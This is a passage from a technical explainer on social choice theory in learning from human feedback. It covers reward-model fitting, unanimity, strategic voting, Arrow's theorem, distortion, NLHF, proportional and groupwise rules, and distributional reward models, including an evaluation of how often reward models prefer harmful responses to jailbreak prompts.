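The last term is the penalty on large scores. The method finds the weights by placing the responses as points in a space where similar texts are close together. A response's weight is the fraction of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with three corners of a square, which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a fourth point close to the last corner, that corner's weight drops to 0.025 and the new point gets 0.395, while the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The two near-duplicates have a combined weight of 0.42, close to the 0.375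 that the corner had alone.

The team tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit scored romance highest on the original data, but art highest once the team added near-duplicates. The weighted fit gave roughly the same scores both times.

This example used one prompt and simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is. Their proof assumes many votes on every pair of responses. The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity and which space of possible responses they choose. A response unlike all the others gets a large weight, even if nobody would want to read it.

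### Unanimous preferences

When each response's score can be set independently, a response that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score. The preferred response also does at least as well against every other response, so its Borda score is higher. Social choice theorists call this property unanimity or Pareto optimality, and every standard voting rule has it.

A reward model can score one response above another that every annotator prefers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows this for linear rewards, where a fixed list of numerical features describes each response and the model learns only a weight for each feature. This resembles training just the final layer of a reward model. In the paper's example, which has six responses and two groups of annotators, the best-fitting weights produce such a ranking. The result holds for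 a broad family of loss functions, including Bradley-Terry's.

A smaller version of their construction fits the grant example. Each response has two invented features, with N at (2, 1), M at (1, 1) and G at (0, 0). High-income students want the sum of the two features to be high, and low-income students want the first feature to be low, so both groups rank the responses as before. G′ is a slightly edited version of G at (−0.001, 0.0015). Both groups prefer G′ to G, high-income students because its features have a higher sum and low-income students because its first feature is lower. With the fitted weights of about 0.76 and 0.30, however, G′ scores about 0.0003 below G.

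Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) give an intuitive explanation in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. When people disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction raises the loss, so disagreement limits how large the weights can grow. The fit has to divide this limited weight among the features, and comparisons that are common or involve large feature differences have the most influence on the division. In the example, students disagree about five of the six pairs, and those pairs differ by whole units. The one unanimous pair differs by thousandths, so it has almost no influence.

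A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily guarantee unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded parameters. However, their counterexamples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. The one for polynomials of degree $d$ needs $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 112 for degree 10. With few enough responses, a flexible model can behave as though each response had its own score.

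Ge and colleagues show that switching to majority labels makes the fit reproduce the majority's ranking whenever that ranking exists and some set of weights can produce it. But no linear rule that uses only the majority's choices can guarantee that the result respects unanimous votes. The rule they propose fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the responses that some set of weights could put there without contradicting a unanimous vote, and places the one that beats the most others by majority vote. Checking which responses qualify takes a series of small linear programs, a standard kind of optimization problem that can be solved quickly. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) also uses linear programs, and finds reward functions that respect both unanimous votes and majority rankings.

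Both approaches replace the usual training loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prefer to keep this loss and change the data. They prove that, under some further assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. No real dataset looks like this, but the result suggests that choosing or reweighting comparisons could help.

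It is unclear how much this failure matters in practice. The constructions rely on pairs of almost identical responses, where getting the order wrong does little harm, and none of these papers measures how often trained reward models contradict a unanimous vote. Large groups are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the property is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A model that preferred a less helpful and more harmful response would clearly be wrong.

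### Misreporting

Borda also gives people a reason to vote dishonestly. In the A, B, C example, the first group wants A to win, but B is ahead by 0.65 to 0.60. Its members prefer B to C, but if they choose C whenever they see that pair, B's average falls and A's doesn't change. Slightly more than 10% of all annotators, or about one in six of A's supporters, would have to do this for A to come first.

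Paid annotators who will never use the system have little reason to misreport their preferences to influence it. The incentive is stronger when a company trains on feedback from its own users, or when an organized group cares how a chatbot handles some topic. These users or groups would need a rough idea of how other people vote, but no technical skill.

Switching to another voting rule can't entirely remove voters' incentive to misreport their preferences. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick one winner without using chance, where at least three candidates can win and voters may hold any ranking. Under every such rule except dictatorship, a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

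*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies two methods that avoid this problem. It calls a method strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. One strategyproof method is random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences. In the grant example, it would choose N with probability 0.8 and G with probability 0.2. The other method is to hold a separate vote on each pair of responses the system will have to choose between. With only two options, voting for the one you like less can't help you.

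Both guarantees assume that people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features. Each vote also covers only two options, whereas a language model chooses among a vast number of possible responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not address how to estimate preferences from noisy votes. For that problem, they point to a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that uses the median of several fitted models and is approximately strategyproof.

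### What Arrow's theorem implies

Paraphrases and dishonest votes change the result for the same reason. Under Borda, the order of A and B depends partly on votes about C. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, concerns rules that forbid this. It considers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more candidates into one collective ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of the following conditions:

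- If everyone prefers one candidate to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two candidates depends only on how each person orders those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

A Bradley-Terry fit with free scores meets the first and last conditions but violates independence. Stanford's chapter describes a weaker independence condition that Borda does satisfy, under which the ranking of two candidates can also depend on how many others each person places between them. Some people consider this an improvement because that number roughly indicates how strongly a person prefers one candidate to the other. It is only a rough measure because it depends on which other responses the developer happened to include.

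Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect method for combining people's rankings into a single ranking. It doesn't show that aligning AI with many people is impossible, or that all methods are equally bad. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that use comparable measures of how strongly people feel, such as averaging utilities, although votes alone don't supply that information. It also doesn't cover methods whose output isn't a ranking.

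Arrow's theorem also requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real disagreements are often more orderly. In the grant example, the responses run from no information about the grant to a full explanation, and each student likes a response less the further it is from their favourite. With preferences like these, majority voting never produces a cycle, so as long as there are no ties, it gives a ranking that meets all of Arrow's conditions. That ranking still puts N first and G last, so the low-income students' loss has a different cause from the problem Arrow identified.

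## What votes leave out, and rules that use the votes directly

The low-income students lose out because votes record which response each student prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose N, M and G were worth 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 to a low-income student, instead of 0.10, 0.50 and 1.00. Everyone would still rank the responses the same way, so every vote would still split 80 to 20. But the averages would be 0.50 for N, 0.48 for M and 0.46 for G, so N would be the best response as well as the most popular. A rule that uses only the votes must treat the two populations identically, so it can't pick the best response in both, however many students vote.

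### Why noisy choices don't solve the problem

In the grant example, students always vote for the response worth more to them. Real annotators are less predictable, and someone who slightly prefers A will choose B more often than someone who strongly prefers A. Vote shares therefore carry some information about strength of preference. Halpern and colleagues explain why this is still not enough. Let $F$ be the link function, which turns the gap between two utilities into the probability that a person chooses the first response. The vote share is the average of these probabilities over the population:

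$$P(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_i\big[F\big(u_i(y) - u_i(y')\big)\big]$$

If $F$ were a straight line, the average of $F$ would equal $F$ of the average gap, and a developer could calculate the average gap from the vote share. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) mentions a similar case, a simple model from 2011 in which each person votes for a response with probability equal to its utility to them. The vote totals are then unbiased estimates of total utility.

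The logistic function flattens as the gap grows, however, so strong preferences count for less than in proportion to their size. Raising a gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the probability, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3. Suppose 20% of annotators prefer A by a gap of 3 and choose it 95% of the time, while the other 80% prefer B by 0.46 and choose A 39% of the time. The vote is tied, although the average gap is 0.23 in A's favour. A population of indifferent annotators would also tie, but with an average gap of zero.

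### Comparing utilities between people

All of this assumes that averaging different people's utilities is meaningful. Economists usually infer a person's utilities from their choices, including choices between gambles. These choices determine everything about the utilities except the scale's zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If N, M and G were worth 0.10, 0.18 and 0.28 to low-income students, every gap would be a fifth of its original size, but these students would still make all the same choices. G's average would fall from 0.60 to 0.456, below N's 0.50. The claim that G is best in the original example therefore depends on a common scale that can't be inferred from the students' choices.

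A seemingly fair remedy is to give everyone the same scale, with 0 for their worst response and 1 for their best. In the grant example, this gives averages of 0.80 for N, 0.49 for M and 0.20 for G, the same order as the votes. Rescaling removes what made the example troubling, which is that a low-income student loses much more by not hearing about the grant than a high-income student loses by reading about it. Most people would accept that comparison, but they would base it on what the money does for each student, not on the voting data.

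*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) connects this to Arrow's theorem, citing d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), who distinguished degrees of comparability between people. Averaging requires that gaps in utility be comparable across people, but not levels, because adding a constant to one person's utilities raises every response's average by the same amount. A rule that favours the worst-off person needs comparable levels.

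### Distortion

If votes can't identify the best response, a developer might still want to know how much a rule can lose. The standard measure is distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the rule achieves. In the original grant example, choosing N gives a ratio of 0.60/0.50 = 1.2, but the same votes could come from very different utilities. If high-income students valued N at 0.01 and G at 0, while low-income students valued G at 1 and N at 0, the ratio would be 0.2/0.008 = 25, and it would grow without limit as the 0.01 shrank toward zero.

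Gölz and colleagues obtain finite bounds by assuming that people's choices are noisy. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, choosing $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u_i(y)-u_i(y')))$. The temperature parameter $\eta$ is the same for everyone and measures how reliably choices follow utilities. At $\eta = 5$, a person chooses the better response 99.3% of the time when the utility gap is 1, and 62% when it is 0.1. As $\eta$ grows, choices become fully predictable and stop revealing how strong a preference is. When $\eta$ is near zero, each choice is almost a coin flip, but the logistic function is nearly straight over that range, so enough votes would reveal the average utilities.

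They prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. This is the slope of the link function at a gap of zero divided by its average slope between 0 and 1, so it measures how far the function is from a straight line.

The population that proves the bound resembles the grant example. Suppose $\eta = 5$ and 20% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response. The rest get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. Votes on every pair then split almost exactly 50 to 50, and small adjustments to the numbers make the ties exact. A's average utility is 0.20 and that of each other response is 0.08, but a developer who sees only tied votes has to guess which response is A. With many responses, the developer will nearly always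 choose a wrong one, whose average utility is lower than A's by a factor of about 2.5.

Bradley-Terry reward learning chooses the Borda winner when nothing limits how far training can move the language model from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion is at most $D(\eta)^2$, and at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large.

| $\eta$ | Minimum for any rule, $D(\eta)$ | Upper bound for Bradley-Terry, $D(\eta)^2$ |
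|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The distortion can be much worse when the model has to stay close to its starting point, as it does in real training. In one example with three responses, C is almost everyone's favourite and appears in most of the comparisons, but the starting model almost never produces it. Training can't raise C's probability by much, so the choice is between A and B, whose scores come almost entirely from how they do against C. If a tiny minority loves B, it will occasionally beat C, and it can end up scoring higher than A, which most people mildly like. In this example the distortion grows exponentially with $\eta$.

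This result requires a large mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the model tends to write. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe a more favourable result by Oko and colleagues from the same year. When both responses in each comparison come from the starting model, and the developer truncates extreme rewards before training on them, distortion grows only in proportion to $\eta$, which is within a constant factor of the minimum. This suggests careful data collection can avoid the worst failures of ordinary reward learning.

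Distortion describes the worst-case population, so typical losses may be far smaller. Because it is a ratio, it requires utilities to have a meaningful zero as well as a common unit. Adding 1 to every utility in the grant example would change the ratio from 1.2 to 1.07 without changing anyone's preferences or the size of anyone's loss.

### Majority cycles and maximal lotteries

A single score also discards information that is in the votes. Suppose three annotators rank responses R, S and T as follows:

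- The first ranks R over S over T.
- The second ranks S over T over R.
- The third ranks T over R over S.

R beats S by two votes to one, S beats T by two to one, and T beats R by two to one. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority preference is circular, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts a tie on every pair, although each pair actually split two to one.

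Any rule that picks a single winner here will pick a response that two thirds of the annotators would swap for another. An alternative is to pick at random, with probabilities that no other choice can beat on average. These probabilities come from a game in which two players each pick a response. Each player's payoff is the majority margin, which is the share of people who prefer their response minus the share who prefer the opponent's.

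| | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| **S** | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **T** | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

One player's gain is the other's loss, and both face the same options, so the best guaranteed payoff is zero. Suppose the row player picks R, S and T with probabilities $p_R$, $p_S$ and $p_T$. The expected payoff is $(p_T - p_S)/3$ against R, $(p_R - p_T)/3$ against S, and $(p_S - p_R)/3$ against T. To guarantee zero, none of these can be negative. They add up to zero, so all three must equal zero, which means the row player picks each response with probability 1/3. Such a solution is called a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984, and note that others have since rediscovered it under different names.

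The probabilities in a maximal lottery don't measure how many people support each response. Suppose 45%, 30% and 25% of a population hold the three rankings above, in that order. R now beats S by a margin of 0.4, S beats T by 0.5, and T beats R by 0.1. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives 50% for R, 10% for S and 40% for T. T has the fewest first choices and the lowest Borda score, but the lottery picks it often because it is the only response that beats R.

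This also explains why a response can become less likely when people rank it higher, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists among the method's weaknesses. If R's margin over S grew and the other margins stayed the same, the extra weight would go to T, and R's probability would fall.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Language models have far too many possible responses to list in a table, but the same game works between whole models. In Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced, each player is a policy, meaning a model's probabilities of giving each response. One policy's score against another is the chance that a random person prefers its response:

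$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

For one prompt with a short list of responses and no other constraints, the solution is the maximal lottery. In practice, developers train the model against opponents built from its earlier versions, and penalize both for moving too far from the starting model. They also need a model that predicts the vote on any pair of responses, because they can't collect votes on every pair.

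Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's distortion is at most $D(\eta)$, so it attains the minimum exactly. Their proof is short. Let $U(\pi)$ be a policy's average utility and $\pi^{\text{best}}$ the policy with the highest average utility among those the training can reach. NLHF's policy can't lose to any reachable policy on average, so it gets at least half the votes against $\pi^{\text{best}}$. For utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, two straight lines bound the logistic curve:

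$$\sigma(\eta(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,u - \big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,v$$

Averaging over people and responses gives

$$0 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,U(\pi^{*}) - \big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,U(\pi^{\text{best}})$$

and rearranging shows that $U(\pi^{\text{best}})/U(\pi^{*})$ is at most $D(\eta)$. The proof for Borda has to use the straight-line bound twice, which is where the square comes from. NLHF's guarantee also holds for any starting model and any choice of comparison pairs that eventually covers them all. In the example with C, the opponents can't produce C often either, so the game compares A with B directly.

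NLHF can keep all the pairwise votes and still ignore a minority completely, as it does with the low-income students. N beats both M and G, so the lottery picks N every time, and it would do the same if the votes had split 51 to 49. The lottery spreads its choices only when the majority's preferences form a cycle or there are exact ties.

### Population-proportional rules

Kim and colleagues want a policy whose probabilities reflect how many people like each response best. In the grant example, the policy would choose N 80% of the time and G 20% of the time, which is the random dictatorship from the previous section. But developers can't compute these probabilities from pairwise votes, because populations with different favourites can produce the same votes.

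The votes do set upper limits. Everyone whose favourite is $y$ votes for it in every comparison, so the share of such people can't exceed $y$'s worst result. Kim and colleagues call this limit $u_y$ and make each response's probability proportional to it:

$$u_y = \min_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y'), \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{u_y}{\sum_{z} u_z}$$

In the grant example, the limits are 0.8 for N, 0.2 for M and 0.2 for G, so the rule picks N two times in three and M and G one time in six each. G gets five sixths of its fair share of 20%. M is nobody's favourite but gets the same probability as G, because the votes are consistent with M being the favourite of up to 20% of students. For some populations the shortfall is much larger. With $m$ responses, no rule based on pairwise votes can guarantee every group more than $2/m$ of its fair share.

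The rule also limits how much a group can gain by voting dishonestly. If low-income students pretended to rank M last, M's limit would fall to zero and G's probability would rise from 1/6 to 1/5, but no further. They would be worse off, because N would become more likely too.

Proportionality conflicts with another common requirement, that a response which beats every other by majority vote should always win. N beats every other response, so a rule that meets this requirement never picks G. Kim and colleagues add a setting that shifts their rule gradually between the two requirements, and tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. With the setting fully at the proportional end, every film got at least 49% of its fair share, but the rule's choice beat a random film in only 60% of votes. The choices of unregularized RLHF and NLHF beat a random film in 78% and 77% of votes, but these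 methods gave some people's favourite films no chance of being picked.

The results were less clear for a small fine-tuned language model. In a synthetic task about favourite colours, the proportional version gave the worst-treated group 9% of its fair share, compared with almost nothing under DPO, but the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. On a general instruction dataset with simulated users, the figure for the worst-treated group rose from 38% to 50% for preferences about style, but only from 13% to 14% for preferences about the level of expertise. These figures were noisy because GPT-4.1 both supplied the comparisons and classified the model's responses by group.

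Rules of this kind use only people's first choices. They also protect a minority by chance, since each low-income student gets G only when the draw selects it.

### Guarantees for known groups

A chatbot that knows something about its users can do better than a lottery. If it knew each student's income, it could give G to every low-income student and N to everyone else. Average utility would be 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.68, higher than any single response achieves.

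Brodkey and colleagues (October 2026) turn this into a guarantee for many groups at once. When groups don't overlap, a developer can run NLHF separately on each. But a user may be both a first-generation student and a parent, and treating every combination of 20 characteristics as its own group could mean about a million separate training problems. Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. For each new user, it mixes the lotteries of all the user's groups, collects one comparison, and uses it to update each of those groups. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds of training.

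With enough data, every group's distortion relative to the best single lottery for that group is at most $D(\eta)$. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the model is allowed to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss.

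The guarantee assumes that developers list the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, both in training and in use. It also assumes that everyone follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same $\eta$, and it covers one prompt with a fixed list of responses. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, GLHF can't improve on the minimum for NLHF. In the grant example, GLHF would help only if the chatbot knew students' incomes or something closely related to them.

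Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. They turned the ratings into utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and measured distortion for the worst-served group among people held out from training. Distortion averaged 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for NLHF. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so NLHF was worse for that group than a random choice. In a second test, an AI model playing different characters rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", and distortion was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for NLHF and 1.74 for a random choice.

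In these main tests, simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher. The theoretical bound is infinite in that case, so the good results come from the data, not the theorem. Results were similar when choices were noisier. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, which probably favoured groups with distinctive tastes. They also assumed that a given rating represented the same value for everyone, so the experiment doesn't avoid the problem of comparing preferences between people.

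### Asking each annotator for more

The other way to protect minorities is to collect better data. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) examine how much a developer can learn from one or two questions per person. They assume linear utilities, meaning that a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its numerical features, with that person's weights in a vector $\theta$.

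Surprisingly, one comparison per person is then enough to identify average utility. Let $q$ be the difference between the features of two responses, and let $Q(q)$ be the vote share for the first. If the developer chooses the directions $q$ uniformly at random, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = \frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[Q(q)\,q\big]$$

where $c_d$ depends only on the number of features. The reason is that the directions any one person votes for are spread evenly around that person's own $\theta$, so their average points the same way.

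This doesn't contradict the result of Gölz and colleagues, because the assumptions are much stronger. The developer must be able to choose any direction and produce a pair of responses that differ in it. For instance, comparing a well-written response without the grant to a clumsy one with it could show that high-income students care more about the writing than about omitting the grant. The proof also gives every person's $\theta$ the same length, which in effect assumes that nobody cares more about everything than anyone else does.

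A developer might also care about how evenly a response serves people. One objective that accounts for this is the average utility minus a penalty proportional to the standard deviation. In the grant example, the standard deviation is 0.20 for N and G but only 0.02 for M, so M scores highest if the penalty is more than a third of the standard deviation. Choosing M isn't obviously an improvement, since moving from G to M lowers utility by 0.50 for each low-income student and raises it by only 0.05 for each high-income student. Developers can consider such objectives only if they know the spread of utilities.

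One comparison per person can't reveal what a population disagrees about. Suppose half of one population wants long responses and half wants short ones, and nobody cares about formality. In another population, half want formal responses and half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. Any two responses that differ in both length and formality will split both populations 50 to 50. The votes look the same, even though a very long response would sharply divide the first population and leave the second indifferent.

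Two comparisons per person can distinguish people who care only about length from people who care only about formality. Suppose the longer response is slightly more formal in one pair and slightly less formal in the other. People in the first group will choose the longer response both times or neither time, while people in the second will choose it exactly once. Ge and colleagues prove that under their assumptions, two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of $\theta$, and therefore any objective that depends on it. A single question also suffices if it asks whether the person strongly prefers one response, provided "strongly" means the same size of gap to everyone. Both results assume an unlimited number of people. The first is hard to apply in practice because many datasets don't record which comparisons came from the same person.

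Halpern and colleagues describe a related result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, who show that asking people to pick the best of three responses can identify nearly everything about a population, again under conditions on how utilities vary. In the grant example, this question distinguishes two populations that produce the same pairwise votes. Among the students, 80% would choose N and 20% would choose G. In the other population from the first section, where nobody puts G first, 80% would choose N and 20% would choose M. However, if people always choose their favourite, even three-way choices don't show how much they prefer it.

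Response times might show how strong a preference is. Echenique and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a boundary, $b$ on one side or $-b$ on the other. The evidence drifts toward the better option at a speed $v$, equal to the gap in utility. The chance of choosing that option is $\sigma(2bv)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model, but larger gaps also produce faster decisions. In the earlier example of a tied vote, which corresponds to $b = 0.5$, the 20% with strong preferences would take about 0.15 units of time on average, and the 80% with weak ones about 0.25.

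Their method weights each choice by how long it took, and estimates $b$ from how rare very fast responses are. They prove that the average of the weighted choices approaches the true average gap, even if each person is anonymous and chooses only once. They tested it on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and $10 later. The estimated preferences had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average of the participants' individually estimated preferences (1 is a perfect match). Choices alone gave 0.993 to 0.994, so there was little room for improvement.

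The method is harder to apply to comparisons of chatbot responses, because annotators spend much of the time reading and standard datasets don't record response times. It also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, so a cautious person who waits for more evidence would appear to have weak preferences, and a careless person who clicks at once would appear to have strong ones. If annotators learned that fast answers counted for more, they could gain influence by answering quickly.

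## Predicting a range of utilities for each response

Most developers don't have response times or answers to follow-up questions. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs only ordinary comparisons. Its reward models output a distribution of utilities for each response.

### How the method works

The mean-and-variance version, also known as a Gaussian reward model, outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response and assumes that its utility follows a normal distribution. The predicted vote share is the probability that a utility drawn from one response's distribution exceeds a utility drawn from the other's:

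$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. If the means differ by 1, the predicted probability that the response with the higher mean is preferred is 76% when both standard deviations are 1, and 64% when both are 2. The model can therefore predict a close vote by increasing the standard deviations, whereas a Bradley-Terry model can only move the scores closer together.

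The categorical version divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten evenly spaced utilities $u_1, \dots, u_{10}$ and outputs a probability $p_i$ for each. It predicts a vote by adding up all the combinations, with ties counting as half:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} p_i(y_1)\,p_j(y_2)\,h(u_i,u_j), \qquad h = \begin{cases} 1 & u_i > u_j \\ \tfrac12 & u_i = u_j \\ 0 & u_i < u_j \end{cases}$$

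The categorical version can represent a distribution with two peaks, such as the value of G, the response that explains the grant, which is 0.50 for most students and 1.00 for the rest. In both versions, the loss for a comparison is $-\log P(y_c \succ y_r)$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The categorical version's training objective also includes a small bonus for spreading out its probabilities, which keeps training stable. Some of the spread it learns may therefore come from the bonus rather than the annotators.

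To measure how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues borrow explained variance from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(y)]}$$

The numerator is the variance in average utility between responses, and the denominator adds the average variance within a response. A value of 1 would mean hidden context has no effect. In the grant example, a student's utility depends much more on their income than on which response they get. The variance between responses is about 0.0017 and the average variance within them is 0.0268, so $r^2$ is only 0.06.

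A developer can also use the distributions to rank responses cautiously, by a low quantile instead of the mean. The 0.01-quantile is the utility that a response falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution it equals $\mu - 2.33\sigma$, so it works like the penalty on standard deviation discussed in the previous section. The true means and standard deviations from the grant example give 0.03 for N, 0.49 for M and 0.13 for G, so M, the brief mention, ranks first by a wide margin. G scores low because a normal curve is symmetric, so a minority that loves a response increases the penalty as much as a minority that hates it.

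### The jailbreak experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using Llama 2, a small model by today's standards. In the original data, a model could guess the criterion behind each comparison from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half aimed to provoke harmful responses. To hide the criterion, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. This made the conflict between the criteria sharper than in the original data and probably added noise, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the original annotators only 63% of the time when it used their criterion.

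In the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness comparisons, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The corresponding values in the categorical version were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, the lower $r^2$ for the combined data indicated that it mixed two criteria. But $r^2$ was 0.53 both for the combined data in the mean-and-variance version and for the harmlessness data alone in the categorical version, so there is no general threshold below which $r^2$ indicates a problem.

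The team then used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. One response in each pair was safe and the other was harmful. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful response, and how often it agreed with annotators about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Trained on | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
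|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by 0.01-quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 0.01-quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When they ranked responses by mean utility, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did. The categorical model failed on 60 pairs, compared with 47 for the ordinary model. Ranking by the risk-averse rule instead reduced the categorical model's failures to 25.

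One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful answer a higher mean utility than the refusal, presumably because the answer was more helpful. But the answer also had a much wider spread, because it rated differently on the two criteria, so its low quantile was below the refusal's.

This is a good outcome when the disagreement is about helping someone commit a crime. But the same rule would penalize a frank answer to a question on which reasonable people disagree, and it can't distinguish the two cases. A developer who knows which criterion each annotator used doesn't need the rule, because they can train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and choose how to combine them. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, distributional learning is more useful when nobody recorded the criterion, for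 instance because annotators interpreted the same instructions differently.

### One person's utilities are linked

Both versions predict votes by drawing the two utilities independently. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces this assumption to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 modelled a comparison as two separate observations, each with its own error. Independence is reasonable for random slips of judgment but wrong for differences between people, because the same person judges both responses. In the grant example, a student's low income makes G very valuable and also makes N, which omits the grant, nearly worthless.

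Suppose a categorical model had learned the correct distribution for each response. G is worth 1.00 with probability 0.2 and 0.50 otherwise, and N is worth 0.10 with probability 0.2 and 0.60 otherwise. If the draws are independent, G beats N whenever G is worth 1.00, which has probability 0.2. G also wins when it is worth 0.50 and N is worth 0.10, which has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The model would therefore predict a vote share of 0.36 for G, but the true share is 0.20. The extra 0.16 comes from combining a high-income student's value for G with a low-income student's value for N, a pair of values that no student holds. A normal distribution with the correct means and standard deviations does even worse, predicting a share of 0.64 for G.

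Training rewards accurate predictions of votes, so it will push the model away from the correct distributions. It may also have no single target, because more than one set of distributions can predict the same votes. Both of the following sets predict an 80 to 20 split on every pair, as in the grant example.

| | N | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 1.00 (80%) or 0 (20%) | 0.50 | 0.25 (80%) or 0.75 (20%) |
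| Second fit | 0.50 | 0.25 (80%) or 0.75 (20%) | 0 (80%) or 1.00 (20%) |

Ranking by the 0.01-quantile puts N last in the first fit and first in the second. Both fits give N the highest average, although G's true average is the highest. More votes on these three pairs would not help a developer choose between the two fits. The mean-and-variance version can't match these votes exactly, but it can get arbitrarily close by giving a wide spread to either N alone or G alone. The low quantile again ranks N and G in opposite orders in these two cases.

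Real reward models score many related responses, so patterns across prompts may favour one fit over another. This may be why the risk-averse rule worked on jailbreaks even though the independence assumption was false there too. A developer can find such a rule useful even when they can't assume that the learned distribution describes the annotators.

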